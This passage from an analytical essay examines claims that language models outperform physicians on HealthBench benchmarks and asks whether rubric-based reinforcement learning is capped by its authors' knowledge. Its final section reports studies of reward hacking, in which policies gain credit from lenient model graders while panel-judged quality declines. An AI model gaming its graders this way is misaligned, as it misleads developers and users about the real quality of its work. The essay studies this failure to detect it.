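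OpenAI limited its claim to its own benchmark, saying that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark" (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The company also cautioned that doctors don't usually answer medical questions in a chat style. The comparison concerns average performance, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that the models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, with emergencies among the weaker areas. Comparing reliability would require the same worst-case figure for physicians.

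HealthBench has since become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project run outside OpenAI, tested eight models of varying strength on HealthBench and found that the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. The project therefore dropped HealthBench from its index but kept HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark.

### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. Its tasks are consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. TechTarget reports that each task has a physician-written conversation with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical professionals, and that physicians also wrote the scoring rubrics. OpenAI calls the checking process "multi-stage physician adjudication", according to Fierce Healthcare's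 *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*.

OpenAI selected the final 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations and deliberately made the set difficult. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations were 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been.

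OpenAI had physicians answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. Their responses scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* added scores for newer models, including results from OpenAI's own tests of competitors' models.

| Responses from | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September 2026 |
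| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |
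| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | April 2026 |

The September scores are each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, which biases them slightly upward, but all six models scored well above the physicians. In April, without the clinical workspace, the best models beat the physicians by only a few points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians.

A lead of a few points could be due to chance or to the testing procedure. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points for the score of a medical system built by their company, TietAI. If the other scores have similar standard errors and are independent of each other, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3.3 points. By that estimate, GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians is inconclusive, although the true standard error of the difference is probably smaller because everyone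 answered the same prompts. The 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of grader also affects scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system runs on Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favored responses that resembled its own. GPT-5.4 could likewise have favored its own responses over the physicians', and a bias of about 3 points would account for most of its lead over them.

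Scores can also depend on how the test software handles the 115 tasks in which the user asks a follow-up question. Some software sends only the last message, such as "now give me a table", without the earlier question. Sending the whole conversation raised the TietAI system's score by 5 to 6 points. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, OpenAI has not documented how it handled these tasks for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

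Most of the larger lead also can't come from medical knowledge stored in the model, because both rows of the table use the same model, GPT-5.4. The clinical workspace, which includes medical literature search, added 10.9 of the 15.3 points. The physicians could search the web too, but they may have searched less thoroughly than software that searches for every answer.

### The June 2026 panel

The third study, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), did not use rubrics. Physicians wrote responses to "representative health conversations" with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with responses from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in other fields, relies on similar comparisons by experts.

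The panel rated accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free ChatGPT users, received higher ratings than the physicians on all five. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model's highest rating was 89.9%, for following instructions. The panel also found fewer serious gaps in its responses than in the physicians', such as missed warning signs, advice that ignored the local health system, or failure to ask for information the answer depended on.

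These gaps are harder to dismiss as matters of style, since missing a warning sign is a medical failure even if the answer is well written. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention how many physicians were on the panel, whether the study controlled for length, or whether the panel knew which responses came from a model. Physicians who regularly review model output would probably recognize much of it even without labels.

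The ratings may also conflict with the rubric scores. LLM Stats' benchmark page *HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.5 Instant at 38.4, about 5 points below the physicians. This figure is doubtful because the same page lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, compared with 60.9 in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its frontier models on a group of health evaluations that includes HealthBench Professional. If the 38.4 is right, the model does worse than physicians on difficult questions from clinicians but better on representative health conversations. The result of a comparison would then depend on the questions and on how the study measures quality.

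### Other explanations for the models' lead

Length and format probably explain part of the lead. Most points in a rubric reward what a response includes, so a page of advice tends to meet more criteria than a paragraph. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, which makes its result more convincing than the other two. But the adjustment doesn't help a physician who writes for a colleague and leaves out what the colleague already knows.

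Physicians also have little practice writing this kind of answer. They talk to patients, ask questions as they go, and write short notes for people who share their training. Developers train their models extensively to write complete, well-organized replies. Mahmoud's account of students who changed their behavior when they expected a checklist suggests that physicians could adapt too. A fairer test would let them practice on rubric-graded prompts, or at least show them high-scoring answers, before measuring their performance on new prompts.

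Such practice can raise a model's score considerably. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.6 scored 50.3 on HealthBench Professional and lost points mostly by leaving out required content rather than by triggering penalties. Training it on examples meant to correct these omissions, and then on other medical tasks, produced Cura 1T, which scored 66.2. This gain of 15.9 points is slightly larger than ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over the physicians. Some of it may reflect new medical knowledge, but a model that learns to include what rubrics usually require can gain many points without learning much medicine.

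Similarly, the TietAI system scored 62.7 using Gemini models that its developers did not retrain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 43.8 in OpenAI's test, almost exactly the physicians' score. The system adds medical databases, instructions for particular specialties and a final check. Its developers repeatedly revised it using results from the same benchmark, so the 62.7 is probably too high. Still, Gemini models can clearly score above 44 with better support, and the same may be true of physicians.

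Selecting difficult prompts is more likely to have hurt the models' scores. Suppose a model and a physician each fail 10 of 100 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a benchmark keeps only the 10 prompts the model fails, the model fails all of them and the physician fails about one. Red teaming selects prompts in roughly this way. HealthBench Professional therefore probably understates how well models compare with physicians on ordinary questions, although newer models will no longer have some of the weaknesses the red team found.

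Selecting for difficulty also favors prompts with wrong or narrow criteria. Any such criteria that survived adjudication could lower physicians' scores more than models' scores if the models have learned what rubric writers tend to expect.

OpenAI also tested its own product on a benchmark it had built, which is a problem even if it ran every test fairly. Feedback from a network of more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses, informs how ChatGPT answers health questions, and the company's health evaluations draw on the same network. Its models may therefore have learned this group's idea of a good answer, while a physician writing a response from scratch relies on their own judgment.

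This can't be the whole explanation, because competitors' models also scored above the physicians. *InclusionMed* provides some confirmation from outside OpenAI, although it used the same rubrics and GPT-5.4 as the grader. GPT-6 Astra scored between 56.5 and 74.0 in each of six specialties, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 49.3 and 67.0. But *InclusionMed* tested no physicians, so the human score of 43.7 comes from OpenAI alone.

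### Good answers and good care

The newsletter AI-Rx objects that the June panel probably measured communication rather than clinical reasoning. It cites a *JAMA Network Open* study of 21 models. The models failed at differential diagnosis (listing possible explanations for a patient's symptoms) 80–100% of the time and failed to reach the right final diagnosis 9–39% of the time.

The panel rated accuracy separately from communication, but a clear and confident answer may also seem more accurate, much as one examiner's overall impression can influence both a checklist and a global rating. The failure rates show that a model can write highly rated answers and still do badly on a test of one part of clinical reasoning. The newsletter gives no results for physicians on the same cases, so the rates don't show that physicians reason better.

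The breakdown in *InclusionMed* gives the objection limited support. The ten highest-ranked models in its index all scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making, with medians of 69.1 and 55.5, so communication raises their average. But without physicians' scores for the same categories, we can't tell whether the models' advantage over physicians is larger in communication than in clinical decision-making.

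Carrying out care is a separate skill from writing good answers. *InclusionMed* also used PhysicianBench, in which a model works through 100 cases in a simulated medical records system, retrieving data, placing orders and documenting what it did. GPT-6 Astra's written answers outscored Claude Fable 5.1's in all six specialties on HealthBench Professional, but Astra completed 46 of the PhysicianBench cases and Fable completed 62.

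None of these tests measured what happened to patients. A patient may misunderstand a good answer, ignore it, or fail to mention a symptom that would have changed it, and a physician who sees the patient can notice some of this. Cruz and Rey-Blanco therefore describe such benchmarks as technical proxies that can't replace clinical trials. A model could write better replies than physicians and still lead to worse care, or write slightly worse replies and help many people who would otherwise get no advice.

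### What a score of 43.7 implies

If the physicians lost points as Kimi-K2.6 did, their score of 43.7 mostly reflects omissions rather than errors. Suppose the tick specialist replies, "That looks like early Lyme disease. Come in this week and we'll start an antibiotic." The reply contains no error, and many patients would be happy with it, but it meets only the first two criteria and scores 14/25 = 0.56.

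The gap between benchmark scores and ordinary judgments of quality is large for models too. Before launch, physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. The same product scored 59.0 on the benchmark. The benchmark's prompts are harder, and its rubrics also require much more than the absence of mistakes.

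The rubrics ask for more than a single physician usually writes, partly because they pool the views of several physicians. Someone writing a rubric also has time to think of everything a good answer might contain, while someone answering the question has to decide what to leave out. PRBench's reviewers, who worked in law and finance, accepted most of the criteria they checked. The comparison with medicine is loose, but professionals seem to accept many more criteria than their own unprompted answers would meet.

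Other explanations for the 43.7 are more worrying. The physicians may not have known the missing points, or may have rejected some of them with good reason. Researchers could separate these cases by showing each physician the criteria that their response failed. A physician who says "of course, I should have mentioned that" knew the point and left it out. If the criterion is new to the physician, they lacked the knowledge, and if they dispute it, the criterion needs review.

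The HealthBench editing result calls for similar caution, because a physician who can't think of an improvement that other physicians would credit may still recognize the better of two responses or spot a dangerous claim. To test judgment directly, researchers could give physicians pairs of strong responses, one of which contains a known medical error, and count how often they choose the one without the error.

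The evidence that models write better answers also depends on physicians' judgment. Physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubrics for both benchmarks, and physicians supplied the ratings in June. The studies therefore show that models have overtaken physicians only if physicians can recognize answers better than those their colleagues write. The studies can't show whether physicians' judgment will remain reliable as models improve further, because an error that the whole panel misses doesn't lower a model's rating.

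The most encouraging result for training is that the rubrics still leave models much room to improve. In the *InclusionMed* tests, GPT-6 Astra met between 74% and 86% of the weighted criteria, depending on what the criteria assessed. It met 76% on medical accuracy, the largest category in the project's benchmarks. Physicians whose own answers average 43.7 have helped write criteria that one of the strongest models still often fails. Some of these criteria will be wrong. If 5% were wrong, and the model failed all of those but met 76% of the valid ones, the wrong criteria would account for about 18% of its lost points, leaving many valid criteria to learn from.

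However, a policy may have trouble learning from them through GRPO. When *Cura 1T*'s developers sampled several responses per prompt from Kimi-K2.6, the best one scored little higher than the average. With so little difference between responses, comparing them would rarely reveal the missing content, so the developers had to supply it in training examples.

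## Whether the authors' knowledge limits what the model can learn

Supplying missing content through training examples, as the developers of Cura 1T did, can bring a policy at most to a full rubric score, where its answers contain everything the rubric's authors thought to require. If the policy could learn nothing more after that, the authors' knowledge would be the upper limit of rubric training.

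### The argument for a cap

Responses that earn the full rubric score of 1 can still differ in quality, but GRPO gives all of them in a group the same advantage. Rubric authors can only reward qualities they thought of, so the reward doesn't train the model to improve these responses in other ways.

This argument is sound, but it shows a limit on the training signal, not on the policy's ability. Response C earned 1.00 on the tick rubric, and a response that also explained how to tell the rash from an ordinary reaction to the bite would earn 1.00 too. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the better response.

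Which passing responses the policy gives depends mainly on what it learned in pretraining and on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before this training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, write out the usual objective, which is the average reward minus *β* times the divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response the probability

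$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*₀ is the starting model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since *R* is 1 for every passing response, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 2% of the time, an adequate one 8% of the time and a deficient one 90% of the time. Excellent and adequate answers pass, and deficient ones score 0.5. With *β* = 0.1, the formula gives the values in the table's fourth column.

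| Answer | Score | Starting model | Trained with the penalty | Trained without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 2.0% | 18.9% | 2.5% |
| Adequate | 1.0 | 8.0% | 75.4% | 91.8% |
| Deficient | 0.5 | 90.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

With the penalty, excellent answers become about nine times as common because training suppresses deficient ones. But excellent and adequate answers receive the same reward, and excellent answers remain a quarter as common as adequate ones, so the average quality of passing answers doesn't improve.

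Without the penalty, the proportions of adequate and excellent answers can shift. The last column shows the result for a very simple policy with one adjustable parameter per answer, trained until deficient answers are as rare as they are with the penalty. Each update raises the probability of common passing answers more than rare ones, so adequate answers displace excellent ones. Real policies share parameters across answers, so neither column is a forecast, but the example shows that two policies with the same average rubric score can produce answers of very different quality.

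The signal may also weaken before answers reach a full score. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe a "high-reward discrimination bottleneck", in which judging criteria as met or not met works well for telling poor answers from acceptable ones but badly for telling good answers from excellent ones.

A single rubric's reward has a cap, which depends on what the authors managed to put into the criteria. There are still several ways for a policy to give better answers than any one author would. The experimental evidence for them is indirect because none of the four main experiments used rubrics written by experts. Three trained models on game records, labels or critiques, and the fourth used rubrics that a model extracted from research papers.

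### Criteria that exceed the authors' own answers

Experts can write rubrics that require more than their own answers would deliver, as the physicians' average score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional suggests. The model's learning is therefore limited by what experts can specify, which may be well above what they can produce.

If a rubric's criteria describe a result instead of a method, a model can learn to solve problems that the rubric's author cannot. For example, a hospital manager may be unable to construct a schedule that covers every shift and gives each nurse two consecutive days off, but the manager can easily write those two requirements, and a grader can check them.

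Recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one only if the rubric's author or the grader can check it. They can rarely check medical advice, because the text of an answer doesn't show whether a treatment works.

### Pooling several specialists

A rubric can combine what different specialists know. Suppose three specialists each know 70% of what matters in a good answer, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a particular point is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so together they cover 97.3% on average.

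However, specialists who trained in the same way and read the same journals will miss many of the same points. Suppose 10% of what matters is unknown to everyone in the profession. Each specialist still knows 70% of the total, which is 78% of the remaining 90%. Together, the three then cover 89% of the total, and adding more colleagues can never bring them above 90%.

| Points that no specialist knows | One specialist | Three specialists | Ten specialists |
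|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 97.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 70% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 70% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In each of these cases, a fourth rubric author from the same profession as the first three adds little. Someone with a different background, such as a pharmacist or a patient who has had the disease, might add more even if they know less overall.

The 97.3% figure also depends on the rubric including every point that any of the three specialists raises, which lets in their mistakes. If each specialist has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake, independently of the others, that mistake has a 14.3% chance of entering the rubric. Requiring at least two of the three to raise a point reduces this to 0.7% but also reduces coverage to 78.4%. A better procedure would let one specialist propose a criterion and the others check it, because people often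 recognize a valid point they would not have thought of.

### Chess models that outplayed the people they imitated

Combining many people's knowledge can also remove errors during training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players up to a certain rating for each model. The models limited to ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500 when they almost always played their highest-probability move.

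This works because weak players blunder in different ways. If most players find the right move in a position and the rest make different mistakes, the right move has the highest probability, and always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that plays moves in the same proportions as the players it learned from can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Voting removes the blunders, and it raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the benefit came from a small number of positions.

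The chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Moves varied less in those games, and the researchers think this left fewer individual mistakes to average out. A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that most players make. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalization. In simulations with artificial experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped models surpass those experts.

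Similarly, one physician's odd requirement might average out if a policy trains on rubrics written by hundreds of specialists, though a mistake that most of them share would not. But the chess models imitated moves and received no reward, so they are only an analogy.

### Drawing out what the model already knows

A policy may also know things its supervisors don't, and training may only need to get it to use that knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the small model and this upper reference point that the larger model covers:

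$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that copied the small model perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

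On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and the model were closer in ability. In reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, it was only about 10%.

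Reward modeling is the closest of these tasks to grading open-ended answers, so the 10% is discouraging for rubrics. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that, on an image recognition benchmark, PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and model widened. It proposes using several specialized supervisors instead of one, much like having several experts contribute to a rubric.

Longer training can undo the gain. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap was large, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse within one pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*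 (2025), also concludes that the strong model should not train too long on weak supervision.

Rubric training may be prone to the same problem, because the policy trains against the same criteria for hundreds of steps. Suppose a policy starts out recommending a better treatment than the one its rubrics name. Early in training, its answers might become more careful and complete while still recommending the better treatment. Later, it might switch to the one the rubrics reward. This is a guess, because Burns and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

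Their setup may also have made success too easy. The strong models had read human-level work on these tasks during pretraining, so training only had to bring out abilities that people had already demonstrated. The researchers warn that knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to draw out. For example, a model that has read the whole medical literature can surpass one specialist by using what other specialists wrote, but doing so is much weaker evidence that training could draw out medical knowledge no specialist has.

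### Weak critics

A weaker supervisor might do better by commenting on answers than by grading them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could help without knowing the solution, by pointing out a missing condition or suggesting a special case to check.

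Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of 60 problems from a mathematics competition on its first attempt and 75.0% after revising its answers with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40.0% by itself. The improvement is two problems, so it could easily be due to chance. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, comments from a smaller model raised Phi-4's success rate from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Part of the IFEval gain probably came simply from the chance to revise. In one comparison, the researchers chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per prompt, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of IFEval prompts without critiques, 88.0% with these bad critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. On GPQA Diamond, ordinary critiques raised the figure from 83.8% to 90.4%, but it was 83.3% with bad ones. The content of a critique therefore seems to matter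 more for difficult science questions.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give, without seeing a critique, the answers they would give after reading a useful one. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions from GPQA, the average score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints but was only 39.3% at the last.

Jin and colleagues decided which critiques were useful by checking whether the revised answers were correct. A supervisor who knows less than the model has no reliable way to do this. The experiments still suggest that specialists could critique answers instead of writing rubrics, since a critic, unlike a rubric's author, can look at the answer first. However, all the critics in these experiments were models.

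### Rubrics extracted from research papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research projects, using model-written rubrics as rewards. For each of 6,872 machine learning papers, Llama-4-Maverick stated the research goal and listed requirements for a good plan, and Claude-4-Sonnet picked the best ten as the rubric. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. For each rubric item, a frozen copy of the same model graded the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines.

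The grader was no stronger than the policy at the start of training, but it had access to the rubric, which contained information from a finished project. The researchers may not have known at the outset that their experiment needed a certain control, but a rubric based on their paper can require it. Similarly, a specialist who wrote the tick rubric after learning how the patient fared could include what nobody knew when the patient asked. Hindsight therefore lets a rubric contain more than its author knew when facing the problem.

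To test the result, the team had 25 machine learning experts compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (± 5.3 points). When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

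This is the best evidence of the four that rubric rewards can improve work that experts value, because the experts who judged the plans didn't rely only on the rubric score. But the improvement was uneven, with the trained model's plans winning 73% of comparisons on likely research outcomes but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. The experts also compared these plans only with the untrained model's, not with plans by the researchers whose papers supplied the rubrics, so the study doesn't show that the model surpassed those researchers.

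In a smaller experiment, the trained policy did score higher than a reference plan written from the paper. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans, and the policy was Qwen3-4B:

| Plans from | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to imitate reference plans | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with rubric rewards, with the drift penalty | 23.3% |
| Reference plans | 24.1% |
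| Qwen3-4B trained with rubric rewards, without the drift penalty | 29.7% |

Training the model to imitate the reference plans made it worse, while training it with rewards from rubrics based on the same papers made its plans better than the reference plans. This fits the idea that a reward doesn't limit a policy to the quality of the reward author's own answers. But the reference plans were easy to beat. Llama-4-Maverick wrote them, and Goel and colleagues describe them as vague summaries that left out many important details.

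Removing the drift penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and its score rose by 6.4 points. The team looked through the plans and found no obvious exploitation of the grader in this run. In the main experiment, however, the grader's scores kept rising after a stronger grader's scores had begun to diverge, so a higher rubric score alone doesn't show that the plans were better.

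Much of the improvement may have come from abilities the model already had. Training on medical papers improved machine learning plans by 15%, although the model could hardly have learned machine learning from medical rubrics. Medical training also improved plans in physics, economics and other quantitative fields more than training on those fields did. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 12.0% to 20.9% even when its grader used only the seven general guidelines, without rubrics for particular goals. The model seems to have learned general habits, such as being specific and justifying each step. Goel and colleagues also suggest that their training may draw out latent planning ability instead of teaching new skills.

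Models graded the plans in all of these additional tests. When the same kind of model jury graded plans that the experts had compared, it had low agreement with them (kappa of 0.30). The cross-field gains are therefore less certain than the experts' 70% preference.

### What a theorem about fixed criteria proves

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a result that seems to make failure unavoidable. For any finite set of criteria *c*₁ to *cₙ*, there is some true measure of quality *R* that no weighted sum of those criteria can predict:

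$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i c_i-b\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error any choice of weights can achieve. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and guessing the average quality every time. For this *R*, no weighting of the rubric's criteria predicts quality better than that guess.

Suppose one criterion rewards recommending doxycycline and another rewards recommending amoxicillin, but a good answer recommends exactly one of the two. Suppose also that the four possible answers (neither drug, only doxycycline, only amoxicillin, or both) are equally common.

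| Recommends doxycycline | Recommends amoxicillin | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

Half of the answers that recommend doxycycline are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of amoxicillin, so no choice of weights makes the total score correlate with quality.

The general proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of all possible ways to score answers. That space has more dimensions than a finite set of criteria can cover, so there is always a measure of quality at right angles to every criterion in the rubric.

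Chen and colleagues infer from this that fixed rubrics are mathematically guaranteed to fail across tasks, and that a rubric's chance of matching true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The theorem doesn't support these conclusions, because it shows only that a bad case exists for every rubric, not how common such cases are. Gupta and colleagues themselves write that they don't intend the theorem as "a theoretical refutation" of how fixed criteria perform in practice.

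The proof starts with the criteria and then constructs a measure of quality that they fail to track. Specialists instead choose criteria because they expect them to track quality. In the example, an author who noticed the problem could replace both criteria with "recommends exactly one of the two drugs", which predicts quality perfectly. The new criterion would also fail to track some other measure of quality, but the author has no reason to care about that measure.

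The theorem also concerns one set of criteria for all prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues propose writing new criteria for each prompt, as per-item expert rubrics already do. This makes the criteria more relevant, but the worst case is still possible, because the same construction works for the answers to a single prompt if there are enough different answers. It also works for an expert's overall rating and for the scores that CARMO produces, because each is a fixed way to score answers, so some measure of quality is unrelated to it. Because this result applies equally to every scoring method, it can't show that rubrics are worse than the alternatives.

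Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how well a rubric predicts quality in typical cases, and the result depends on which answers they test. A rubric can rank a weak policy's answers well but fail to distinguish between the trained policy's answers once they all pass. Successful training can thus lead to the theorem's worst case even when specialists chose the criteria well.

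## When the rubric score rises and quality does not

Training can raise the rubric score without improving quality long before responses reach a full score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns more reward without getting better at what the reward's designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The grader may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even when the grader applies it correctly.

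### Grader error during training

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The model-written rubrics came from the RubricHub collection and had only positive weights. In each subject, the team trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training, so the policies could not adapt to the panel's particular mistakes.

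On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by giving undeserved credit, which it did in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts.

To follow these errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts per subject. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated what share all three panel members rejected:

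$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Here *N* is 1 if criterion *k* for prompt *i* is newly credited, *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and *w* is its weight. If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 40 points and the whole panel rejects 26 of those points, *E* is 65%.

| Subject | Training grader | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
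| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits among new ones can rise even if the grader errs as often as before, because genuine improvements become rarer, so a rising share doesn't by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the grader. But in medicine the responses also got worse. The panel's score for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and ended at 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

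Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own mistakes. On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. But the measure also misses some undeserved credit, because it counts a credit as wrong only if all three models reject it.

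Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. The graders accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36%), treated something implied as stated (35%), or accepted a related but different claim (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

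The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's score rose (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing around when the panel's score peaked. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, both changes came at step 250, when the training reward still gave no reason to stop.

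This test also showed how much of the model's ability the training left unused. When the untrained model could see the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75 on medical prompts, about twice the best score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without seeing the rubric.

### The same failure with physicians' criteria

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found a similar divergence with physician-written criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. Training reward rose in both runs, while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

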